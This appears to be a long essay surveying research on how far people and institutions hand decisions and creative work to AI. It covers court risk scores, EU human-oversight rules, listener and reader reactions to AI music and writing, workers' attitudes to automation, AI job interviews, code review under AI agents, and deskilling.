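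*Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* recounts that the British Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat has criticised colleagues for drafting parliamentary speeches with ChatGPT and warned them not to outsource their judgement. How much judgement an MP outsources depends on when she opens the chatbot. She gives up little if she has already settled on her argument and wants a better opening paragraph. The speech may look similar if she instead asks what to think about a bill she hasn't read, but she has then handed over most of what her voters elected her to do.

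That also makes the practice hard to measure. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes public registers that the German, Swiss and British governments use to list AI projects. A register can list a tool that a ministry has bought, but it is much less likely to record that a civil servant asked a chatbot for a recommendation and wrote it up in her own words for a minister to sign.

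Courts were using risk scores before 2019. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The judge therefore still makes the decision, at least formally, but the reasons she gives in court need not show how much the score influenced her.

Judges often use these scores less than lawmakers intended. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, but judges handed over less of the decision than the law's supporters had expected. The economist Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly, and that the change faded as judges went back to their old habits.

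From 2014, job centres in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the kinds of help they could get. Staff could change the result, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. In effect, the program made nearly all the decisions for which staff were formally responsible. Poland later abolished the system.

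The contrast between judges and clerks fits Logg and colleagues' finding that national security professionals gave little weight to advice of any kind. A judge has higher status, a more secure job and a longer habit of trusting her own view of a case than a clerk with a queue at her desk. Forecasts about "government" will therefore overestimate how much some officials rely on AI and underestimate it for others, unless they specify which officials will be using it.

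### Whether an official's veto is enough

Many laws try to keep people in charge by requiring a human to oversee the machine. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires this for high-risk systems, which include many used in welfare, policing and the courts. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand each system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

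An official with these powers can disagree with the machine, but she may have good reasons not to. If she releases a prisoner who then commits a crime, she can point to the score if it recommended release, but the mistake is hers alone if she overruled it. She may also lack the time to disagree. With 60 files to get through in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, and forming an independent view of a difficult one could take an hour, even if she knows about automation bias.

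Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, made the broader case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms. The evidence suggested to him that they mostly can't, and the over-reliance seen in laboratory tasks supports his conclusion. He also argued that the rules make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty program by pointing out that a human has the final say, and when something goes wrong, the clerk is blamed instead of the people who bought or built the program.

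How often officials depart from a program's recommendations is only a rough guide to whether Green is right. Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 benefit claims wrong, and officials reverse 50 of its decisions. If all 50 were mistakes, the number of errors falls to 50. If the officials picked the 50 at random, they would on average correct 5 mistakes and spoil 45 good decisions, leaving 140 errors, which is more than if they had never overruled the program. The Polish figure shows that staff rarely used their power, but nobody can say how often they should have used it without knowing how often the program was wrong.

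The best reply to Green is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), because it covers decisions where the machine was wrong. Staff on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval.

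These workers had information of their own, which many overseers lack. They had taken the call and could look up the family's records, so they could spot a strange score. A clerk who sees only the data the program has already used has little basis for disagreeing with it. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But it sets no minimum time per case, and an official whose manager counts how many files she closes can make little use of that authority.

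Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before an agency could go ahead. This would give citizens some leverage over the state, which a clerk's signature does not. An agency could test its oversight without much difficulty by adding files with known errors to the normal workload, under normal time pressure, and counting how many its staff catch.

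## Music, writing and art, 2022 to 2026

People can choose what they read and listen to, but not whether a program checks their tax returns. Programs that turn a typed request into a picture or a poem became widely available in 2022, and programs that produce whole songs followed soon after.

The most detailed recent survey is about music. Deezer, a French streaming service, pays the polling company Ipsos to question 9,000 people in eight countries each year. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% wanted clear labels on AI music, including tracks made only partly with AI. About 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods, and 60% wanted the major charts to exclude it, up from 52% in 2025.

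Far fewer said they would avoid AI music themselves. Only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45% in the first survey (Deezer, 2025). In that first survey, 40% said they would skip such a track without listening. In 2026, 61% said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. Most respondents therefore never claimed they would refuse AI music, and playing a labelled track doesn't contradict asking for labels. Asking for labels also requires no effort from respondents, and Deezer, which sells software for detecting AI music, has a reason to publicise the demand.

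Respondents were more tolerant of AI as a helper than as the main creator. While 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, 45% found it acceptable for that artist to use AI to produce, mix or master one.

Using AI more doesn't seem to have made people like it more in music. Across the eight countries, the share using AI at least weekly rose 13 points in a year, to 49%. Over the same year, the share of Americans who considered it a valuable tool for musicians fell 17 points, to 37%. These figures are averages for different groups, but they look more like Loewenstein's example of noise, which irritates people more over time, than like something people come to enjoy as they use it.

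### Changing the label

A survey can't show whether people dislike AI works themselves or only the idea that AI made them. Researchers can separate the two by changing only the label, as Logg and colleagues did with advice. One randomly chosen group reads that a person made the work, another reads that AI did, and a third sees no label. To measure how much people like the works themselves, researchers can also compare unlabeled AI works with unlabeled human works.

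In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery tested whether people could tell AI poems from human ones and how they rated each. They had ChatGPT 3.5 write poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, and used the first ones it produced. The 1,634 people who tried to tell these from the poets' own work were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 696 people rated poems on seven-point scales. Readers who believed AI had written the poems rated their quality about 0.8 points lower than readers who believed a poet had. But the AI poems scored about a point higher than the poets' own, and according to Nature Asia, readers who knew nothing about the source also preferred the AI poems.

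If the two effects add up, a correctly labeled AI poem would still be rated about 0.2 points higher than a correctly labeled human poem. That gap reflects the readers as much as the poems, since 90% of participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the poems themselves in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He could be right even though readers rated the AI poems higher, because Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked them for being easier to understand.

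The largest body of evidence on prose is *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans, who ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants in 2023 and 2024. Readers gave creative writing lower ratings when they believed AI had written or helped write it. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports an average penalty of 6.2%. Humanising the AI and describing the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty.

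A newer experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), found no reliable effect of the label, but its results are compatible with Berg's. Todasco and Cesare gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories by Claude. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. The rating with Claude's name was about 4% lower than with a human's, which is not far from Berg's average, and the experiment was too small to detect a penalty of that size.

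Readers in the newer experiment did infer effort from the label: they thought the story had taken about 148 minutes to write when it was labelled as a person's work and 6 minutes when it was labelled as Claude's. Those who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more, though enjoying it may have led them to give longer estimates. Of the original 300 participants, 14% couldn't correctly identify the author, although the label had appeared directly above the story. Todasco and Cesare excluded them from the analysis, but a publisher's readers will include many people like them.

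Haverals and Martin (2025) went further in *The human-authorship halo* and switched the labels. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells one incident on a bus in 99 ways, and they had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech.

| Labels on the two passages | People who chose the AI passage | AI models that chose the AI passage |
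|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Switching the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points. Some of that shift may reflect respect for a famous name, because the human label mentioned Queneau. The researchers repeated the test with neutral labels, but only on the AI models. In percentage points, the models' bias was two and a half times people's. A magazine that used an AI to sort its submissions might therefore treat declared AI work more harshly than its readers would.

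Studies of pictures show a similar split. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, participants couldn't reliably tell AI images from human-made ones and liked the AI images more. Haverals and Martin also cite experiments on journalism in which readers trusted identical articles less when they were labeled as machine-written.

### When expert readers changed their minds

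In Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, expert readers disliked AI prose even when it was not labelled as AI. Chatbots and graduates of leading American writing programmes produced competing passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The judges were 28 expert readers, who had the same training as the writers, and 516 general readers with college degrees.

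When the chatbots worked from instructions and examples, the trained readers preferred the AI passage for its writing quality about 27% of the time, judging by the odds in the paper. General readers preferred it about 57% of the time. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, 30 in all. After that, the trained readers preferred the AI passage 58% of the time, and the general readers preferred it 70% of the time.

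The trained readers had evidently been rejecting clichés and other habits of chatbot prose, and most of their objection disappeared once those habits were gone. A novelist who says she will never prefer a machine's page to a good writer's may sincerely believe she is stating a principle. But if reading a better page would change her mind, she was predicting what engineers could achieve, like the driver who meant only the cars of 2016. She may still be right about books, because a 450-word passage can't test plot or character over a whole novel.

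### What a blind preference shows

The most widely quoted result on music comes from the first Deezer survey, in which all 9,000 participants heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated. Deezer reports that 97% failed to tell which were which. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), the tracks were rock samples, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

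If passing meant classifying all three tracks correctly, about 12% of participants would have passed by tossing a coin for each track, but only 3% of them passed. So they probably weren't just guessing. They may have shared a wrong assumption, such as that anything that sounds like a rock band is one, or many may have said they didn't know. Three tracks are also too few to represent AI music in general. Still, 71% of participants were surprised by the result, which suggests they had expected to hear the difference. People who plan to avoid AI music by ear therefore probably overestimate their ability to do so.

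The effect of an AI label seems to depend on the kind of music and on the listener. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) describes experiments by Shank and colleagues in which people liked classical excerpts less when they believed AI had composed them, but liked electronic music equally well either way, perhaps because it already sounds machine-made. Stammer and colleagues also played AI-generated pieces from several genres to 178 people. Listeners' general attitude towards AI best predicted how much they liked the pieces. The researchers asked about that attitude after playing the music, though, so some people may have judged AI more harshly because they had just heard pieces they disliked.

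A blind preference for AI work shows that people find it at least as pleasing as human work, but not that they would still want it if they knew where it came from. People can reasonably care who made something, just as a mother prefers her own child's drawing to a better one by a stranger. A listener who says she wants songs by people and then unknowingly picks an AI song in a blind test may still be right about what she wants. To prove her wrong, a researcher would have to watch her choose a song that she knows AI made.

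In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 34 listeners preferred an AI-generated piece of calm music to a human one, and 32 of them thought a person had composed it. They may have liked it for that reason, in which case their choice shouldn't be called a preference for AI. Another possibility is that they assumed it was human because they liked it, which is how Porter and Machery explain why readers mistook AI poems for human ones.

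### Uploads and listening

Deezer's detection software also makes it possible to compare how much AI music people upload with how much listeners play. Simpson's *Daily deliveries keep increasing*, CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026) and Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* give the company's figures from different dates.

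| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of new uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 18,000 | 18% | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | – |
| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

AI music's small share of streams overstates people's interest in it, because fraudsters upload AI tracks and have automated accounts play them to collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. At that rate, genuine listening to AI music would be between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams, far less than anyone would have forecast if they expected listeners to accept AI songs as soon as they became plentiful.

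The comparison isn't quite fair to AI music, however. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which explains part of the low figure. New uploads also compete with decades of recorded music, and most songs by unknown human musicians probably get very few plays too. The right comparison would be between new AI tracks and new tracks by unknown human musicians, on a service that treats both alike.

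Wendel reports that in October 2026, nearly 57% of more than 53,000 subscribers who had brought their playlists to Deezer from other streaming services had at least one fully AI-generated track in them, while 74% of streaming users in the survey thought they had none. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users would be wrong about their own playlists. But the groups may differ, and a single track among a thousand is enough to count. The comparison also covers only what people have now, so it doesn't show whether they would keep the track once they knew.

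Wendel (2026) announced in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer users will be able to switch off AI music in search results before the end of the year. This will allow a better test of people's predictions. Deezer cites the 45% who said in 2025 that they wanted a filter. If far fewer use the switch, that would be a positive prediction gap, though some who want a filter will not use it because they never hear of it or look for it. The switch may have little effect on listening, because AI tracks are already excluded from recommendations.

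AI acts have nevertheless reached the charts. Simpson writes that "Celebrate Me", which an artist called IngaRose made with the AI music program Suno, reportedly reached number one on the American iTunes chart in April 2026. Few people still buy downloads, so it is unclear how many sales that took. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) describes AI projects among the top-streaming artists on Spotify, which is stronger evidence of popularity. A few AI acts can be popular even if people listen to very little AI music overall, because charts leave out the thousands of songs that nobody plays. Neither report shows how many listeners knew the music was made with AI.

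### What human authorship is worth to a buyer

The label experiments are good evidence that people place some value on human authorship, but they don't measure the human premium in money. A reader who enjoys a story 6% less because of its label might pay the same for it, or might refuse to buy it. Streaming figures don't measure the premium either, because a subscriber pays the same monthly fee whatever she plays.

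Production costs at least indicate how large the premium would have to be. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculate that training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, about 0.3% of what their human writers would charge for a novel of that length. That implies a fee of about $27,000. The fee comes to $2.70 a copy over 10,000 copies, which many readers might pay to have a human author, but $54 a copy over 500, which few would pay. The gap is narrower in practice, because the machine's text would need a lot of work before it was fit to publish. But these figures suggest that a modest premium could support popular novelists and still leave obscure ones exposed to competition from AI.

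Readers can pay extra for human work only if they can recognise it. The detection program Pangram caught 97% of the passages that chatbots wrote from instructions, but only 3% of the passages from the models trained on an author's books. Readers therefore depend on writers to be honest, and *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports that writers tend not to disclose AI use even though readers expect them to. Berg's penalty helps explain why, because it also applies to work written with AI's help. A writer who admits that a chatbot fixed her second chapter risks lower ratings for the whole book.

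### Writers who let AI set the style

A writer who takes her plots and phrasing from a chatbot hands over more than a reader who enjoys an AI story. The reader has accepted one piece of work and can pick up a human novel the next day, but the writer's audience gets the chatbot's choices of plot and phrasing under a human name. The writer may also hand these choices over without deciding to, much as Go professionals came to play the same openings as the engines.

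*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, summarises several experiments on how AI affects the variety of people's writing and ideas. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a chatbot-style model produced a less varied set of essays. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more like one another. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a model also came up with more similar ideas, even though each person felt more productive.

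Individual writers can't easily notice when AI makes their work more like other people's. Suppose 50 people ask a chatbot for a story about the sea, and 20 of them accept its suggestion of a lonely lighthouse keeper. Each of the 20 may have a better story than she would have written alone, and may truthfully say that she chose the idea. Only someone who reads all 50 stories would notice the loss of variety. Most of these writers would probably have said beforehand that they wouldn't let AI set their style, and most would probably say afterwards that they hadn't.

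The experiments may exaggerate how much AI assistants make writing more alike. Participants in a short task have little reason to reject a usable suggestion, whereas a novelist has a reputation to protect. Writers also imitated one another long before chatbots, so AI-assisted writing should be compared with writing shaped by a literary fashion, not with the work of people writing alone in a laboratory. The similarity may arise because everyone consults the same assistant. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles could expose writers to a wider range of ideas, but might also distract them.

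Researchers also disagree about whether the convergence extends beyond style. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that AI risks standardising reasoning as well as language. But Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, also summarised in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found that the core content stayed the same while the writing became more uniform and less complex. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) claims, based on randomised trials, that AI can also influence the views people express. If so, a columnist who asks AI only for smoother sentences may publish a slightly different opinion.

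The evidence that people adopt AI's vocabulary is weaker than the evidence that their texts become more alike. Comas-Forgas and colleagues warn that AI is pushing academic writing towards a polished, generic register, but words that chatbots use often can spread through journals because chatbots wrote some of the sentences. To show that people had adopted the words, researchers would need to find them in unscripted speech or in essays written without AI. Writers who get the words from a chatbot can return to their old style by writing without it, but those who have absorbed the words may not notice that their style has changed.

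## Jobs and tasks, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that programs would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

By 2025 hospitals wanted more radiologists than ever. Deena Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Steve Lohr (2025) reports in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Its radiologists had still handed over many tasks to software, such as measuring kidney volume, which they used to do by hand.

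Part of the explanation is that radiologists spend only some of their time interpreting images, 36% in a 2012 study that Mousa cites. If software did all of that work, a department with the same number of patients could manage with 64% of its staff. It would need its full staff again if the number of patients rose by about 56%, and Mousa argues that doctors order more scans when scans become faster and cheaper.

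Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His forecast treated a role as if it were one task. He knew the technology as well as anyone, yet he expected hospitals to hand over far more than they have. Logg's researchers, by contrast, underestimated how much influence people would give algorithms.

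### What Americans say they would allow

For *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults which jobs they would let AI take. Each person rated about ten occupations from a list of 940, first with AI as it was at the time, and then with an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The share of occupations they supported automating rose from 30% to 58%, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

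These are percentages of occupations, so they don't mean that 58% of Americans favour automation. Only about 25 people rated each occupation, so the totals are more reliable than the result for any single job.

Respondents found it morally repugnant to automate about 12% of occupations, however good the AI was. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports repugnance scores on a scale from 1 to 7, including 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, 5.52 for athletes and 2.17 for file clerks. The athletes' score fits what happened in chess and Go, where spectators kept watching human players long after machines played better.

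Respondents were also reluctant to automate many jobs they did not find sacred. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a reprint of a Harvard article by the Shanghai university SUFE, reports that 42% of occupations lacked public support for automation even with the better AI, and mentions nuclear reactor operators and bakers. If that 42% includes all of the 12% that people ruled out on principle, about 30% of occupations lacked support but were not ruled out on principle.

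The rise from 30% to 58% suggests that many people refuse because the machine isn't good enough yet, like the driver who meant only the cars of 2016. But the study's design may have exaggerated the shift. Participants rated the same job twice, and before the second rating the researchers told them that AI was both better and cheaper, which left few reasons to refuse except moral ones. Friis and Riley also didn't ask people about their own jobs. Riley warns that "maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening", in which case they would accept less automation than their answers imply.

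Even people who firmly refuse to hand a job to AI are objecting to it taking over the role. SUFE reports that 94% of respondents favoured using today's AI to help human workers. A parent who told Friis and Riley that childcare must stay human might never object if a nursery kept all its staff but used software to plan the children's day and write the reports that parents read.

### What workers want from AI agents

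In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers how much they would want an AI system to do tasks from their own occupations if it could do them completely. Before rating each task, workers thought about whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their job. Of the 844 tasks rated, 46.1% had an average answer above the midpoint, but only 7% reached "a lot". Among those who were at least moderately in favour, the most common reason was to free time for more valuable work.

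The study's best-known result, that workers in 45.2% of occupations most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, comes from a question about how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who wants nothing to do with a task may still answer that it needs a lot of collaboration, because she doubts an agent could do it alone. The answers are therefore partly forecasts about the technology and could change as agents improve, even if workers' wishes stay the same.

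By one measure, workers had handed over less than they wanted to. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude in the winter of 2024–25. This doesn't prove that the workers misjudged what they would hand over, because those occupations may employ few people, or their employers may not have allowed chatbots.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents at work and at home, and found a similar mixture. Respondents wanted AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of answers and none of it in 16.0%. Some wanted the agent to do the work but leave the final decision to them. One wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming".

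The researchers call this bounded autonomy and think participants often favoured it, but it looks less common in their own count. When participants described in their own words how they wanted the AI to work, 48.0% of the answers asked it to carry out the task or take some action, and only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule. Many more would probably have asked for that right if the survey had mentioned it. But if people don't think of it unprompted, an agent's designers will largely decide how much approval it seeks.

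Respondents who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do slightly more of that task than those who hadn't, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale after adjusting for trust and other factors. Using AI may have made them more willing to hand over work, or people who were already more willing may have been more likely to try it.

### Applicants who could choose their interviewer

A job applicant has more at stake than a survey respondent. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring for customer service jobs in the Philippines paying about $280 to $435 a month. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. Of the applicants given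 a choice, 78% chose the AI.

The AI interviews also led to slightly more hiring. The table gives each outcome as a share of all applications assigned to that kind of interview.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the workers hired this way were no less productive. The AI covered 6.8 of the required topics on average, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters, and its interviews were more consistent.

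The firm's recruiters had a lower opinion of the AI. Of the 173 who answered a survey, 61% expected its interviews to be of lower quality, and 48% expected fewer of its hires to stay. They were less pessimistic about job offers, with 36% expecting fewer, 49% no difference and 15% more. Most recruiters failed to foresee the increase in offers, but the 49% who expected no difference were only mildly wrong. Their forecasts are weaker evidence than those of Logg's researchers because the firm collected them after the experiment, when many of the recruiters had already evaluated AI interviews. Recruiters might also be reluctant to predict that a machine would do part of their job well.

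The 78% is also not evidence that applicants handed over more than they expected to, because nobody had asked them beforehand what they would choose. The procedure may have favoured the AI too. If applicants didn't choose in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to decide, and by then it was easiest to keep talking to it. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago business school where Jabarian works, suggests that applicants may have seen the AI as fairer or liked the more standardised interview, and points out that it was available at any hour. In the firm's survey, 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by people.

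They also gave up less than it seems from the figure, because the AI only asked the questions. A recruiter still listened to the recording or read the transcript, looked at the test scores and decided. Even so, about 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7% had technical trouble.

Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi later modelled what happens when a firm notices this. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, the firm can then treat the choice as a sign of ability, which leaves weaker applicants worse off than if it had assigned interviewers at random. An applicant could therefore know which interviewer she would pick but not foresee how that choice would hurt her.

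The experiment covers one firm, one country and one kind of job, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out. Applicants for senior jobs, who have fewer openings to choose from and more to discuss, might well prefer a human. Jabarian also took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

### Programmers who stop approving each step

Programmers leave better records of what they delegate than most workers do, because their tools keep logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can let it proceed without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reports that new users let it work without asking throughout about 20% of their sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

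Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong, which can be a sensible way to supervise. The comparison is skewed, though, because people who disliked the agent will have stopped using it, leaving a larger share of people who trusted it from the start in the experienced group. Even experienced users kept some approvals in most of their sessions. The logs show more delegation with experience, but Anthropic did not ask users beforehand how much freedom they would grant, so it is unclear whether they expected this.

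After an agent writes code, a programmer submits it as a pull request, a bundle of edits that a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had given its engineers a "2x" mandate. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

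People at the company may nevertheless have reviewed more code than before. The study also estimates that pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier level. If the two sets of figures cover the same period, then for every 100 pull requests before the mandate, of which people reviewed 89, there were 180 afterwards, of which they reviewed about 122. The number reviewed would have grown by over a third, while the number that no colleague looked at would have grown about fivefold, from 11 to about 58.

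It is hard to tell how much harm this did. Engineers later reversed more changes, but reversals grew more slowly than pull requests, which is a good sign unless fewer people were looking for mistakes. When people did review AI-written changes, they took them seriously, leaving about 9% more comments and taking about 20% longer than on other changes.

Other data suggest a smaller decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those with no detectable AI involvement throughout the period, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 points lower. But reviewers' comments per line of code fell by about half from early 2024, on human-written code as well. Some of the code counted as human-written may have come from AI, because the study could detect only AI use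 that left traces.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and try to change, are less strict. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the accepted pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Surprisingly, contributors with little stake in a project got their AI-assisted changes accepted faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members.

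A team can try to keep up by having AI do the reviewing too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed and interviewed developers, doesn't support the idea that this solves the volume problem. Its interviews suggested that teams turned to AI reviewers because they already had too much to read.

### Why organisations delegate more than their members want

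The "2x" mandate could lead to unread code even if nobody at the company wanted that. An agent can write a change in minutes, but a colleague still needs about as long as before to understand it. A manager who sets a target for output but none for reading has decided, perhaps without noticing, that people will read a smaller share of the code.

Competition can push a firm the same way. Applicants for call-centre jobs in the Philippines often apply to several recruitment firms at once, so a slow firm loses them. By Jabarian and Henkel's figures, if a firm uses AI to interview 10,000 applicants, about 662 of them start work. A firm that uses human interviewers would need nearly 11,800 applicants to supply as many. Its clients can take their business elsewhere even if its recruiters and managers believe that people interview better.

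High labor costs don't always lead to automation, however. American hospitals pay radiologists more than half a million dollars a year and for a decade have had a strong incentive to replace them. They haven't, because the software does only part of the job and a person has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Riley warns that businesses may also drive customers away if they automate work in which buyers value a human touch.

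Managers also have personal reasons for taking advice. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch had experienced managers forecast sales after receiving a recommendation from either a marketing expert or an AI. They also varied whether the managers could plausibly blame the adviser for a bad forecast. A manager can defend a bad forecast to their boss by pointing to advice from a respected expert or an AI with a good record, but not from an inexperienced trainee. When managers could share responsibility with the adviser, they cared less about accuracy and more about protecting themselves.

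These managers generally preferred to share blame with a human, contrary to the common worry that managers will use AI to avoid blame. They were willing to share it with an AI mainly when they found it socially competent, which the researchers measured by how easy it seemed to interact with. Sharing blame was therefore a weaker reason to defer to the forecasting software of the time than to a colleague. It may become a stronger reason now that AI systems can explain a recommendation fluently and answer a sceptical boss's questions.

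Rules meant to keep people responsible can have the opposite effect. Aschauer and colleagues cite a finding by Fildes and Goodwin that forecasters make fewer and smaller changes to a forecast when they must justify them in writing. Suppose a firm requires managers to give a written reason whenever they depart from the software's sales figure. They will make fewer corrections, even good ones, because accepting a bad figure requires no explanation.

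### Losing the skill to take work back

Someone who plans to keep the final say also needs to keep the skill to exercise it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors used the AI in some examinations but not others. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after.

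The most likely explanation may be that doctors who had grown used to the program's prompts looked less carefully when it was off. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have lost much lasting skill in three months. Although a missed adenoma is as bad for the patient either way, a lapse in attention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in workload or in the kind of patients examined without AI could have contributed. With 1,443 patients, the true fall could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

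*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers worked with an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who mostly had it write the code. A quiz taken straight after one short task can't show how programmers develop over years, but the result resembles Vazquez Nuñez's account of Go students who followed an engine's moves and learned little from them.

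The two studies point to different risks. An experienced doctor can probably regain lost habits, but a beginner who always works with AI may never form them. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, hospitals would now have fewer people who can tell when the software misreads a scan.

### A refusal with legal force

Workers who don't want a machine to decide whether they keep their jobs can do little about it on their own, because the employer chooses the software. In 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar rule in 2025.

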